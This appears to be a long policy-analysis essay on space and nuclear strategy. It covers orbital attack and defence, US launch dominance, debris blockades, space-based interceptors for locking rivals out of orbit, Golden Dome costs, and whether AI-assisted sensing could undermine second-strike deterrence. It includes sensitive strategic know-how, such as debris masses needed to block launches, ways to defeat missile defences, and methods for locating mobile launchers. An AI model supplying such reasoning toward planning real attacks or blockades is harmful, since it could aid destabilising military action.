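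Crawford's answer is a federal world government that divides power between levels and admits each new colony as a member from the start. He points out that the United States grew from 13 states to 50 this way, with one civil war and no state lapsing into totalitarianism. But the American colonies already had a sense of common identity, as Crawford acknowledges, and humanity has much less of one. If a federation covering everyone became tyrannical, its citizens would also have no free neighbours to help them. To enforce Deudney's ban for several centuries, the federation would have to stay strong and trustworthy for longer than the US Constitution has existed.

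Several powers could instead police one another, so that none had to trust a single enforcer. Each would need its own means of shooting down rockets and destroying mines, so they would have to keep some of the weapons that advocates of restraint want to abolish.

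## Could one power shut the others out of orbit?

The weapons that several powers would need to police one another would also help a single power keep the others out of space. Until industry beyond Earth can build its own machines, the equipment for every mine and solar collector has to be launched from Earth. A power that could stop other countries' rockets while launching its own might turn a modest head start into a monopoly. It would have to keep its own satellites working in the meantime, which depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in orbit.

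### Attack and defence in orbit

American strategists have generally assumed that the attacker has the advantage. In *Space*, Townsend (2018) sets out their reasons before disputing them. A satellite is easy to predict and hard to move, and it has nothing to hide behind. Moving may also take it out of its useful position, so an attacker can succeed just by forcing it to move. Every kilogram of armour displaces a kilogram of cameras or radios, while a weapon is cheaper and needs to do only one job. Many large military satellites take nearly ten years to design and then fly for another 10 to 15, so the weapon is usually newer than its target.

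Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, gives figures for that last point. In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million shooting down one of its own failed spy satellites, which was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Goodman calculates that the attack cost at most a quarter of the satellite's value. Goodman also compares 24 GPS satellites, worth $11.9 billion, with a jammer costing tens of thousands of dollars. This comparison is less fair because the jammer blocks reception in only one area.

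Goodman expects the attacker's position to improve. Cheaper launches can put more weapons into orbit, refuelling would let those weapons manoeuvre more, and better tracking makes it harder for a defender to hide anything. But Goodman calls space "offense dominant" only in the loose sense that attack is easier than usual, though perhaps still harder than defence.

Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that the side that attacks first in orbit can keep the initiative. On land, an advancing army weakens as it moves away from its supplies, while the defender can hide and fortify positions. In Kleitz's view, these effects largely disappear in orbit. Kleitz proposes a "parallel offensive", in which a state defends itself by immediately striking back instead of trying to protect each satellite. Kleitz accepts that this may increase the temptation to strike first, but hopes that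 deterrence and arms control can limit the danger. Striking back immediately would also leave very little time to check whether the first attack was real.

Townsend replies that the individual satellite doesn't matter, because armed forces need the message or the picture and can get it in other ways. If an enemy jams a signal, the user can switch to another frequency or satellite within moments, and the enemy must search again. Commercial satellites also carry military messages alongside those of other countries, so a careless attack could bring a third party into the war. Townsend made this argument when about 1,700 satellites were active, and nearly nine times as many are now in orbit. Townsend (2020) later predicted that further constellations would shift the balance towards defence. The main exception is missile warning, for which Townsend found no commercial substitute.

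Large numbers of cheap satellites can reverse Goodman's ratio. If a small satellite costs $1 million to build and launch, and the missile that destroys it costs $40 million, destroying 1,000 satellites costs $40 billion and replacing them costs $1 billion. The attacker would also have to destroy satellites faster than they could be replaced. The United States put about six payloads a day into orbit in 2025, which would more than make up for losses of five a day.

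A 2023 article in War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, argued that replacing satellites this quickly would make anti-satellite weapons matter less and less. In *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) likewise expect the outcome of a war in orbit to depend more on which side's industry can sustain launches through a long fight than on a surprise first strike.

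Replacing lost satellites has limits as a defence. Goodman points out that the Space Force can't move all its missions to small satellites. Some attacks affect many satellites at once, and FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) lists nuclear attacks on large constellations among the threats the United States now has to deter. A burst of launches may also alarm a rival, which, Goodman notes, can't be sure that the rockets are carrying replacements and not weapons.

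Still, for most services the defender's best protection is a supply of rockets. A country with few rockets can't defend itself this way. A country that lost all access to orbit would eventually lose its satellites, even if nobody fired at them.

### How much launch capacity the United States has

Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of global launch capacity once its new rocket, Starship, is flying. Starship is over 120 metres tall, and SpaceX intends to make it fully reusable.

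The American share is much smaller when measured by number of launch attempts. PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) puts SpaceX at 170 orbital attempts in 2025, about 52 percent of the world's total, which implies roughly 325 attempts worldwide. China made about a quarter of the total and Russia about 5 percent.

Weight is a better measure for anyone who wants to build industry in space. Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that the world launched about 2,000 tons of payload in 2024 and that one Starship could carry 100 to 150 tons. Most of that 2024 payload was American. If all other countries together can launch 300 tons a year, the United States would need to launch 29,700 tons a year for a 99 percent share. That would take roughly 200 to 300 Starship flights. SpaceX flew its smaller Falcon 9 rocket 165 times in 2025, so this rate isn't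 absurd.

Starship is a long way from flying that often. It first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on its fourteenth test flight. Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, reports that it released working Starlink satellites and completed nearly two orbits, fewer than planned. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early, and the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico. Hundreds of flights a year would require SpaceX to recover and relaunch both stages routinely, but Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026) still called Starship a "planned reusable" transport.

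Other countries will improve too. CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* mentions recent Chinese milestones in recovering boosters, the skill that made Falcon 9 cheap. But if other countries tripled their launch capacity to 900 tons while Starship made 250 flights carrying 125 tons each, the American share would still be about 97 percent.

Analysts disagree about how secure the American position is. FPRI thinks the American private space sector "has no true competitor". In a workshop summary, CGSR (2025), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warns that the United States is "poised to lose its long dominant position" and blames a lack of sustained leadership. Both could be right, because FPRI was describing companies, while CGSR was describing the country's whole strategic position.

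Leadership in launch can also change quickly. United Launch Alliance, an American firm, dominated the field by the mid-2000s, and SpaceX overtook it about a decade later (O'Connor and Curlee, 2025, *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*).

So an American share of 99 percent is a plausible forecast if Starship works well, but a poor description of 2026. Even a share that large would not give the United States control over who reaches orbit. In the example with a 97 percent American share, the other countries launch three times as much as before. Launching thirty thousand tons of American cargo would not stop a Chinese rocket from carrying twenty tons, so the United States would have to block other countries' rockets to shut them out.

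### Why debris makes a poor barrier

Filling low orbit with debris is perhaps the crudest way to shut other powers out. Moorhouse examined one scenario in which debris builds up by accident as many countries launch more satellites, and another in which somebody spreads it on purpose.

A simple formula gives the number of collisions that a rocket should expect on its way through low orbit:

C = nσvT

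Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to the rocket and T is the time it spends among them. If collisions happen at random and any one is fatal, the rocket's chance of getting through is e^(−C).

Moorhouse assumes that a rocket has an area of 100 square metres and crosses the debris in about 500 seconds. From the rate at which debris disables satellites today, he estimates that each square metre suffers about 10^-11 fatal hits per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives C = 5 × 10^-7, or one lost rocket in two million launches. The risk is tiny because a rocket leaving Earth crosses the debris in minutes, while a satellite stays there for years.

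For the accidental scenario, Moorhouse models the number of objects in low orbit, N, with another equation:

dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

L is the number of new objects each year, λ is the share that leaves orbit each year, and β sets how quickly collisions create more objects. Collisions grow with the square of N because doubling the number of objects doubles both the number that can be involved in a collision and the number each one could hit.

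If 3,000 objects are added each year, 5 percent leave orbit each year and β is one in a million, the number of objects never stabilises. Starting from 20,000, it passes 200,000 within 35 years. At that launch rate, about 11 percent would have to leave each year for the number to stabilise. Moorhouse's "wild guess" is a 25 percent chance of a runaway debris cascade by the end of the century. He thinks a cascade would be more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators kept breaking disposal rules and didn't get much better at avoiding or removing debris.

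The model overstates how far a cascade could go, because collisions break up existing material without adding any. Moorhouse therefore estimates the aftermath separately, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how finely the debris would break up. He also estimates the effect of deliberately spreading fragments of the most damaging size:

| Debris in low orbit | Expected fatal collisions per launch | Chance of getting through | Fatal collisions per satellite per year |
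|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0000005 | Almost certain | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| After a cascade | 0.005 | 99.5% | 2 |
| After a cascade with 50 times the mass | 0.25 | 78% | 100 |
| About 60,000 tons spread deliberately | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 5,000 |
| About 600,000 tons spread deliberately | 100 | Practically zero | 50,000 |

The study gives 6,000 and 60,000 tons for the deliberate cases, but both figures seem to be too low by a factor of ten because of a unit conversion error. Its formula gives 5.8 × 10^8 kg for 100 collisions per launch, which is 580,000 metric tons. The corrected figures make a blockade much harder. Even the lower one, 60,000 tons, is about four times the mass of everything now in orbit, and launching it would take at least 400 Starship flights. At Moorhouse's price of $1,000 per kilogram, that would cost $60 billion instead of $6 billion, although he expects launch prices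 to fall by about 98 percent over 15 years.

An accidental cascade would be far worse for satellites than for rockets passing through. In the more severe case, a launch company would have to send up about 128 rockets for every 100 that got through, which would be expensive but tolerable. A satellite that stayed at the same height without extra protection would last three or four days.

Debris released deliberately could in theory stop all launches. With an average of ten collisions per launch and no additional protection, a country would need about 15,000 attempts for an even chance of getting one rocket through. Shielding improves the odds much faster than sending more rockets. If shields stopped 99 percent of dangerous fragments, the expected number of fatal collisions per launch would fall from 100 to one, and more than a third of rockets would get through.

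Moorhouse thinks shields that good are feasible. A Whipple shield, the type that protects the International Space Station, has a thin outer sheet that shatters a fast fragment into a cloud. The cloud spreads out across a gap before it hits the main wall, so no single spot takes the full force. Moorhouse calculates that an aluminium wall about 0.7 cm thick behind such a sheet could stop a two-gram fragment travelling at 10 km per second. Without the sheet, the wall would have to be about 4.6 cm thick.

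For a rocket the size of Falcon 9, which weighs about 30 tons without fuel, that means roughly 10 tons of shielding with the outer sheet or 75 tons without it. The rocket's own tank walls could provide some of the 10 tons. The calculation covers the whole rocket, but the booster drops away before reaching the debris, so only the upper stage and its cargo would need protection. Larger rockets would carry shielding more easily because surface area grows more slowly than volume. The biggest uncertainty is whether someone could design debris that a Whipple shield wouldn't break up.

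A debris blockade also has political problems. Debris spreads around the Earth, so the country releasing it can't aim it at one rival, and it would destroy that country's own satellites too. Small fragments fall out of orbit, so the country would have to keep replacing them, and the hundreds of launches needed would be hard to hide. Other countries could attack the launch sites or rush their own spacecraft out before the route closed.

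The plan would make the most sense for a power that already had a self-sustaining base beyond Earth and no longer needed the route. Moorhouse finds this case the most worrying, but doubts that the plan would work. A power strong enough to withstand everyone else's response could probably dominate the Earth directly. It also couldn't simply throw rock from the Moon into low Earth orbit. Vehicles would have to slow the rock down, and their capacity would limit the operation just as rocket capacity does on Earth.

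Debris could still ruin low orbits for years, and an isolated state with few satellites might threaten to create it. Moorhouse thinks the world economy could cope without low orbit, but countries would lose satellites that monitor arms agreements and detect missile launches. He worries that this could make a nuclear first strike more appealing.

### Shooting down rockets as they climb

Moorhouse's debris study did not cover weapons that attack rockets directly, though Moorhouse warned that they could be far more effective. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) took up that question in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* and distinguished "soft" from "hard" lock-out.

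In a soft lock-out, a first mover might, without using force, fill the most useful orbits with data centres or claim the best sites on the Moon, leaving latecomers with worse ones. Stone and colleagues estimate that this would add $49 billion to $73 billion to the roughly $1 trillion cost of building a comparable presence in space. That increase of 5 to 7 percent would be a nuisance, but no serious rival would give up because of it.

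Hard lock-out means destroying other countries' rockets with space-based interceptors. The United States already wants such interceptors for Golden Dome, its planned missile-defence system, and they might also be able to hit a rocket carrying satellites. Unlike debris, interceptors could block other countries' launches without blocking their owner's.

Stone and colleagues estimate that a system sized for today's fixed launch sites would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, and $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. The 20-year figure averages $30 billion to $80 billion a year, which the United States could afford. They compare the 20-year total with an estimate of about $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome over the same period. As far as Stone and colleagues know, nobody had estimated the cost of such a lock-out before, so there is little to check their estimate against. A rival that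 built more launch sites, or launched from ships, would raise the cost.

The technology is also unproven. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, notes that the constellation doesn't yet exist, and Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, reject the whole project. Their objection to missile defence may not apply fully to a launch blockade, because missing one rocket does much less harm than missing a warhead that may destroy a city. But a blockade has to work every day for decades, whereas a missile shield may have to work only once.

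How much one rocket matters depends on its cargo. If interceptors destroy nine rockets in ten, a rival that launches ten has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through. If they destroy 99 in 100, the rival needs about 70 launches for an even chance. Losing 69 rockets to deliver one communications satellite would be a disaster, but the losses might be worthwhile if the surviving rocket carried machines that could mine an asteroid and build more of themselves, and the blockading power couldn't find and destroy them afterwards.

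### How rivals could fight back

A rival wouldn't have to accept such losses. Stone and colleagues suggest that it could overwhelm the interceptors with rapid launches or destroy them with anti-satellite weapons. Either would be easier than defeating the whole constellation, because only a small part of it is within reach of a given launch site at any moment. Townsend's argument about dispersal applies less well to interceptors, because a message can be rerouted through another satellite, but an interceptor over Brazil can't cover a gap over China.

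Forethought lists jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as further possibilities. Jamming could cut interceptors off from the sensors and commanders they rely on for targets. Their owner could let them choose their own targets, but then software would decide whether to destroy a rocket that might be carrying astronauts. Hacking could be worse, since thousands of nearly identical satellites may share the same flaw, and one intrusion could then disable them all, including the spares.

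China and Russia already have ground-based lasers. Such lasers can draw on a large power supply because it doesn't have to be launched, and interceptors in low orbit would regularly pass over them. But clouds can block a laser, and a blinded interceptor might still work if other satellites could guide it.

A rival could disrupt the blockade's supply of replacement interceptors by striking launch sites. Interceptors in the lowest orbits would need regular replacement because of air resistance. American capacity depends on a small number of launch sites, which makes a 99 percent share more fragile than it sounds. But a rival that attacked sites in Florida or Texas would have to be ready for war with the United States.

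Stone and colleagues also expect rivals to threaten war on Earth. This may be the most effective response to a blockade, because it doesn't require them to win in orbit. A government that lost access to space would have good reason to see the blockade as a threat to its survival, and the blockading power would have to decide whether a monopoly that might benefit it only decades later was worth the risk of war. The threat would be weaker if the interceptors could also stop nuclear missiles.

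AI might help the first mover design better interceptors and coordinate thousands of them, but it might also help a rival find flaws in the interceptors' software or build rockets faster. To get lasting control from a blockade, the first mover would have to keep it working through all these changes until its industry in space outgrew Earth's.

Stone and colleagues put the chance that one power shuts the others out of orbit at about 5 percent. They give about 85 percent to a "serious" case, in which growth in space produces a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still make up, and shutting rivals out adds only a little to that lead. The remaining 10 percent is for the case in which power in space simply reflects power on Earth. The 85 percent seems high unless one already expects AI to set off very fast growth, which most economists don't. The 5 percent is easier to accept, because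 a blockade would have to survive many countermeasures for a long time.

### Building the weapons without using them

According to Forethought, Parrack expects the United States to build the capability for a blockade but hold back from using it. The United States could build it without planning a blockade, because missile defence is reason enough to put interceptors in orbit. Restraint is plausible because the first use would mean destroying another country's rocket, perhaps in peacetime and with no attack to justify it.

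Rivals might not find this very reassuring. They would see weapons that could cut them off from space and would have to trust every future American president not to use them. If they thought a blockade was coming, they would do better to act while the constellation was small and their own rockets could still get through. FPRI reports that China has already invested in an orbital bombardment system meant to overcome future missile defences in space.

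The United States would find restraint hardest if China were pulling ahead on Earth. Parrack and Davidson discuss whether a lead in space could make up for this disadvantage during an industrial explosion. A government that had considered a blockade too dangerous while it was ahead might see its interceptors as a last chance to avoid defeat once it expected to lose on Earth.

An unused capability could also be useful in negotiations. Parrack and Davidson think it could shape a "grand bargain" between the United States and China even if no space race happens. The United States might, for example, promise China access to orbit in return for concessions on AI. China would have more reason to make such a deal before the interceptors were in place, while it could still hope to limit their number.

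## Could orbital weapons and AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

Blockading orbit, like other attempts at domination, is dangerous because the target may have nuclear weapons. A state with an economy one hundredth the size of its rival's can still refuse orders if it can destroy the rival's cities. Anyone who wanted lasting control over the rest of humanity would need a way to overcome that threat.

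Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Weapons that an enemy could destroy in a surprise attack don't deter that attack, and their owner has a reason to fire them early in a crisis. Nuclear states therefore build many silos, put missiles on trucks and hide them in submarines. AI and satellites might find the launchers before they could fire, and orbital interceptors might stop the missiles that survive a first strike.

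These methods are much more dangerous together. Suppose a state has 100 missiles, and its enemy has a defence that can engage ten at once and stops each with 80 percent probability. If the state launches everything, about 92 missiles get through. If the enemy first destroys 90 of the missiles on the ground, about two of the remaining ten get through. So even a small defence can worry a state with a large arsenal. But the enemy would still have an 89 percent chance of being hit at least once, which most governments would find unacceptable.

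### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the project now called Golden Dome. He called for interceptors in orbit and for defences against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", a group that includes Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described narrower priorities. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), a first stage, due by 2028, will link existing systems to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, will rely on newer technology such as directed energy.

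Congress provided nearly $25 billion for Golden Dome in 2025, but later funding is in doubt. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion for 2027 through a one-off budget bill and only $398 million through regular spending. In November, Senate appropriators said that relying too heavily on the one-off bill "threatens the success" of the project, and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget. A former defence official warned that month that the project might not survive Trump's presidency, partly because its branding ties it to him personally (Waterman, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, 2026).

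The total cost is also in dispute. Guetlein puts it at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has refused the CBO's requests for briefings, so the two estimates may cover different systems. Interceptors in orbit are the largest source of the gap, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*.

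Twelve companies are competing to build those interceptors, for prizes the Space Force expects to total $3.2 billion. Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Guetlein*, lists the four tests they face: a design with working components, a version that can go into space, proof that it works there, and proof that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. All 12 had passed the first test by August, and flight tests begin in 2027. Each team that passes the second test will receive $126 million, and the first to finish will receive another $40 million.

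The rest of the system is further along. In July the military ordered 36 missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, 2026). The first large-scale tests covered software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026).

Golden Dome may never include weapons in orbit. Guetlein has told Congress that if the orbital interceptors aren't affordable, "we will not go into production", and leaving them out would reduce the budget office's cost estimate to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026).

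### Reaching a missile in time

An intercontinental missile burns its engines for roughly three to five minutes. It is easiest to find and hit during this boost phase, because the flame is very bright and the warheads are all still on board. Once the engines stop, the missile releases its warheads and any decoys, which coast through space for about 20 minutes. There is no air to slow the lighter objects, so a balloon decoy can travel alongside a real warhead.

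Before an interceptor can hit a missile during boost, an infrared sensor has to spot the flame, software has to work out where the missile is going, and the system has to assign the interceptor. The interceptor then leaves the satellite that carries it, fires its own engine and rams the missile. If it has 125 seconds left and flies at 4 km per second, it can reach targets up to 500 km away.

An orbiting interceptor with a range of 500 km covers a circle of about 785,000 square km, and the Earth's surface is about 510 million square km. If interceptors are spread evenly, about 650 must therefore be in orbit for each one in range of a given launch site. They can't stay above the site, because a satellite in low orbit crosses a circle that size in little more than two minutes.

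Using tilted orbits that skip the polar regions reduces the number of satellites needed, but the budget office's design still requires 7,800 interceptors to engage only ten missiles at once. It would put two interceptors in range of each missile, with 390 in orbit for each one in range. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the office's estimate of $743 billion for this layer over 20 years. Drag from the thin air at 300 to 500 km would bring each satellite down after about five years, so the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 over that period to keep 7,800 in place.

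### Interceptors needed against each adversary

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) present the most detailed public model of how the number of interceptors needed depends on the enemy in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*. They adapted a method that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990 to argue for Brilliant Pebbles, an earlier American plan for small orbiting interceptors. Canavan and Teller assumed that a Soviet SS-18 missile would take 600 seconds to finish releasing its warheads. Using data on a space rocket derived from the SS-18, Lair and colleagues estimate that the missile's engines burn for 245 to 264 seconds.

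Their calculation amounts to:

N = 4m sin(L) × (R / d)²

N is the number of interceptors in orbit, m is the number of missiles launched together, L is the northernmost latitude the system covers and R is the Earth's radius. The reach, d, is the radius of the launch area plus the distance an interceptor can fly in the time available. That time is the missile's burn time minus the delay before the interceptor fires.

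Lair and colleagues considered delays of 15, 30 and 45 seconds and interceptor speeds of 4, 6 and 8 km per second. They think 4 km per second is the most feasible. The table gives their results for that speed and a 30-second delay:

| Target | Missiles launched together | Time from launch to last useful hit | Interceptors in orbit | Initial cost | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean mobile missiles | 4 | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
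| Densest Chinese silo field | 110 | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| Russian Sarmat silo field | 34 | 345 seconds | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

Across all the speeds and delays, the number ranges from 958 to 9,141 for North Korea, 5,950 to 33,007 for China and 629 to 2,906 for Russia. Starlink, by comparison, has about 10,500 satellites.

The Russian figure is low because Sarmat, the SS-18's successor, is a heavy liquid-fuelled missile that burns slowly, and because the model allows another 100 seconds for interception while the missile releases its warheads. Lair and colleagues acknowledge that most of the warheads would escape in that time. By their formula, hitting the missiles before the engines stop would take about 5,500 interceptors. They estimate that an anti-Sarmat constellation of twice the size would cost about $4 billion, but their table implies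 $23 billion.

The number of interceptors rises in direct proportion to the number of missiles launched together. It rises much faster as burn time falls, because the interceptor has less time to fly and the area it can reach depends on the square of the distance. Applying the formula to the Chinese field gives:

| Burn time | Interceptors against 10 missiles | Interceptors against 110 missiles |
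|---|---|---|
| 250 seconds | 1,300 | 15,000 |
| 190 seconds | 2,500 | 27,000 |
| 100 seconds | 12,000 | 130,000 |
| 60 seconds | 52,000 | 575,000 |

The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would weigh only about 5 percent more. A report to an American government panel in the 1980s reportedly estimated that cutting the burn to 60 seconds would reduce the payload by less than 20 percent. So China could increase the number of interceptors needed about fivefold by building slightly heavier missiles with shorter burns.

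Many of the other assumptions favour the defence. The interceptors reach full speed instantly, never miss, and cost $1.3 million each to build. A comparable kill vehicle on an American ground-based interceptor cost the equivalent of about $60 million. The model also sizes the constellation for one Chinese field at a time. Two of China's three new fields are only about 380 km apart, so missiles launched from both at once would draw on many of the same interceptors.

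### The defenders' case

The North Korean result rests on an unnecessarily pessimistic assumption, a 100-second burn that North Korea may not be able to achieve. American officials said that the Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled North Korean missile, burned for 289 seconds. With that burn time, the formula gives about 410 interceptors against four missiles, down from 5,646. North Korea has since tested solid-fuelled missiles, and a 190-second burn would raise the number to about 1,100.

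Defenders can therefore make a reasonable case for stopping a few missiles from a small state, or one fired by accident. According to C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025), the budget office said that year that a constellation aimed only at rogue states could be smaller and cheaper. But even this case may not last, because American intelligence expects North Korea to have 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035. Stopping all of them if they were launched together would take about 13,500 interceptors, assuming a 190-second burn.

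Defenders can add that a shield of this size is neither meant nor able to cancel the Russian or Chinese deterrent. Russia has about 330 land-based intercontinental missiles and 192 on submarines, and the budget office concludes that either country's current forces could overwhelm a shield designed to stop ten missiles.

Some supporters, such as Obering (2026) in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, argue that the United States must also be able to defend itself against China and Russia. Obering, who directed the US Missile Defense Agency from 2004 to 2009, thinks even an imperfect shield would make an attack less likely, particularly a small strike meant to frighten the United States into backing down, because the attacker couldn't predict which missiles would get through. Orbital interceptors would destroy some of the missiles, and ground-based ones would engage the rest. He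 considers this far more feasible than in the 1980s because launches are cheaper and AI could let interceptors share tracking data and divide up targets themselves.

Uncertainty should discourage a limited attack, as Obering expects, but it also makes it harder for Chinese planners to know whether China could retaliate after an American first strike. Because Trump's order names peer adversaries and a later president could enlarge the constellation, those planners can't rely on Guetlein's narrower aims, and their safe response is to build more missiles.

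### How Russia and China could respond

Russia and China have objected to Golden Dome from the start. They criticised it in a joint statement on strategic stability in May 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*. A year later they called it "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to Wang's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* reports that the second statement also called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START. That treaty had limited American and Russian nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026.

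These objections are partly political, but both countries also have practical ways to respond. Lair and colleagues trace the two countries' approach to Soviet plans from the 1980s to both get missiles past a shield and attack the shield.

A state could try to get past the shield by building more missiles, shortening the time their engines burn, or launching cheap unarmed ones to use up interceptors. It could also fire its silo-based missiles first, then send mobile missiles through the gap left once nearby interceptors were used up. In 2017 Russia tested an arrangement that gives each warhead its own small engine, so that one hit after the main engines stop can't destroy them all.

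Other weapons avoid orbital interceptors. In October 2025 Russia announced tests of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that stays in the atmosphere, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Golden Dome is supposed to stop cruise missiles too, but that requires separate sensors and weapons.

Attacking the constellation may be cheaper still. A 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended Brilliant Pebbles. Today's Chinese and Russian anti-satellite missiles probably cost much more than the weapons in that study. Lasers or a nuclear explosion could also disable interceptors, and American officials have said that Russia is working on placing a nuclear weapon in low orbit.

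Lair and colleagues consider most ways of getting past a shield of orbital interceptors fairly harmless, but not attacks on satellites. Dazzling lasers and nuclear weapons in orbit would make any crisis more dangerous. They conclude that the interceptors aren't worth building.

*Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble*, published by Space4Peace, a campaign against weapons in space, warns that rivals might strike before the shield neutralised their deterrent. A nuclear attack for that reason seems unlikely in peacetime, since it would bring the retaliation the attacker fears. An attack on a half-built constellation seems more plausible, because it would kill nobody directly. In a crisis, a government that expected to lose most of its missiles to a first strike and the rest to interceptors would also have more reason to fire early.

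### Finding missiles on trucks and in submarines

Mobile launchers and submarines are harder to target in a first strike than silos, whose locations are fixed and have long been known. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles had already made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. AI strengthens their argument because satellites collect far more images than analysts can examine. Software can search the images for vehicles shaped like missile launchers, compare them with intercepted radio signals and identify the roads and garages a missile unit tends to use. Cheaper launches also allow more satellites, which can photograph the same area more often.

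An attacker has to know where a launcher will be when a warhead arrives. Suppose the launcher is a truck that drives at 60 km per hour, and a warhead destroys anything within 3 km. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so the truck could be anywhere within 30 km of its last known position. Covering that circle would take about 100 warheads. If the missile came from a nearby submarine and arrived in ten minutes, about 11 would be enough. Trucks that have to stay on roads are easier targets, and a truck whose crew hasn't noticed the attack may not move at all.

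The attacker also has to find nearly all of the defender's nuclear forces at once. If it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, its chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require a 99.9 percent chance against each launcher. The attacker couldn't rehearse against the real force, so it would have to trust software that nobody had tested under wartime conditions. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly doubt that AI will soon give any state the near-certainty that a disarming strike requires.

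The side hiding its launchers can respond too, by keeping them in tunnels, moving them between satellite passes and building decoys. If it had 100 launchers and 900 convincing decoys, an attacker aiming two warheads at each would need 2,000, more than the 1,550 that New START allowed each country to deploy. Russia's laser weapons already protect some of its mobile missiles by dazzling the satellites that look for them. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help states deceive an enemy's sensors as well as improve their own. A machine-learning detector might be easier to fool on a large scale, because a disguise that works on one image may work on thousands.

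Submarines are much harder to find from space. Radar waves barely penetrate seawater and light doesn't get far, so a satellite would have to detect a faint disturbance at the surface. Magnetic detection doesn't help from orbit because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance. At 500 km it is a billion times weaker than at the 500 metres from which an aircraft might search. Satellites can see a submarine leave port, but after a day at a quiet five knots it could be anywhere in about 155,000 square km of ocean.

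Underwater sensors and drones are a bigger threat to submarines, and AI could help them distinguish a submarine's sound from background noise. Small fleets are the most vulnerable. Britain's deterrent rests entirely on submarines, and it may have only one at sea at a time, so an enemy that could track that one would come much closer to disarming Britain than to disarming Russia. China is strengthening its submarine-based nuclear force. It tested a submarine-launched intercontinental missile in July 2026 and defended its military modernisation as legitimate after a US-led group criticised the test, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026).

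If a state could no longer hide its missiles, it could plan to launch them as soon as it detected an attack. That would preserve deterrence but leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. Better tracking is therefore more likely to lead to a false alarm than to a successful disarming strike.

### What cheaper launches and AI-run factories would change

Lair and colleagues assume that SpaceX will charge about $4,200 per kilogram to launch interceptors on its Falcon 9 rocket. A 4 km-per-second interceptor and its carrier satellite together weigh 715 kg, so launch makes up about 70 percent of their total cost. At $500 per kilogram, the price the budget office expects from rockets like Starship, the constellation against the Chinese field would cost $45 billion instead of $118 billion.

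Cheaper launch would help faster interceptors even more, because they need heavier rockets. An 8 km-per-second version weighs 5,420 kg with its carrier satellite, but about 7,100 of them would be enough to cover the Chinese field. The cost of that constellation would fall from $171 billion to $28 billion, making it one of the cheapest options instead of the most expensive. These figures are based on the assumption that even the fastest interceptor costs only $1.3 million to build.

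The budget office, by contrast, expects each satellite to cost $22 million on average, with launch accounting for less than 5 percent of the total. If that is right, cheaper rockets would save little, and large savings would have to come from manufacturing, which AI and robots might make cheaper. If they cut the cost of each satellite to a tenth, the office's initial 7,800 satellites would cost about $17 billion instead of $172 billion.

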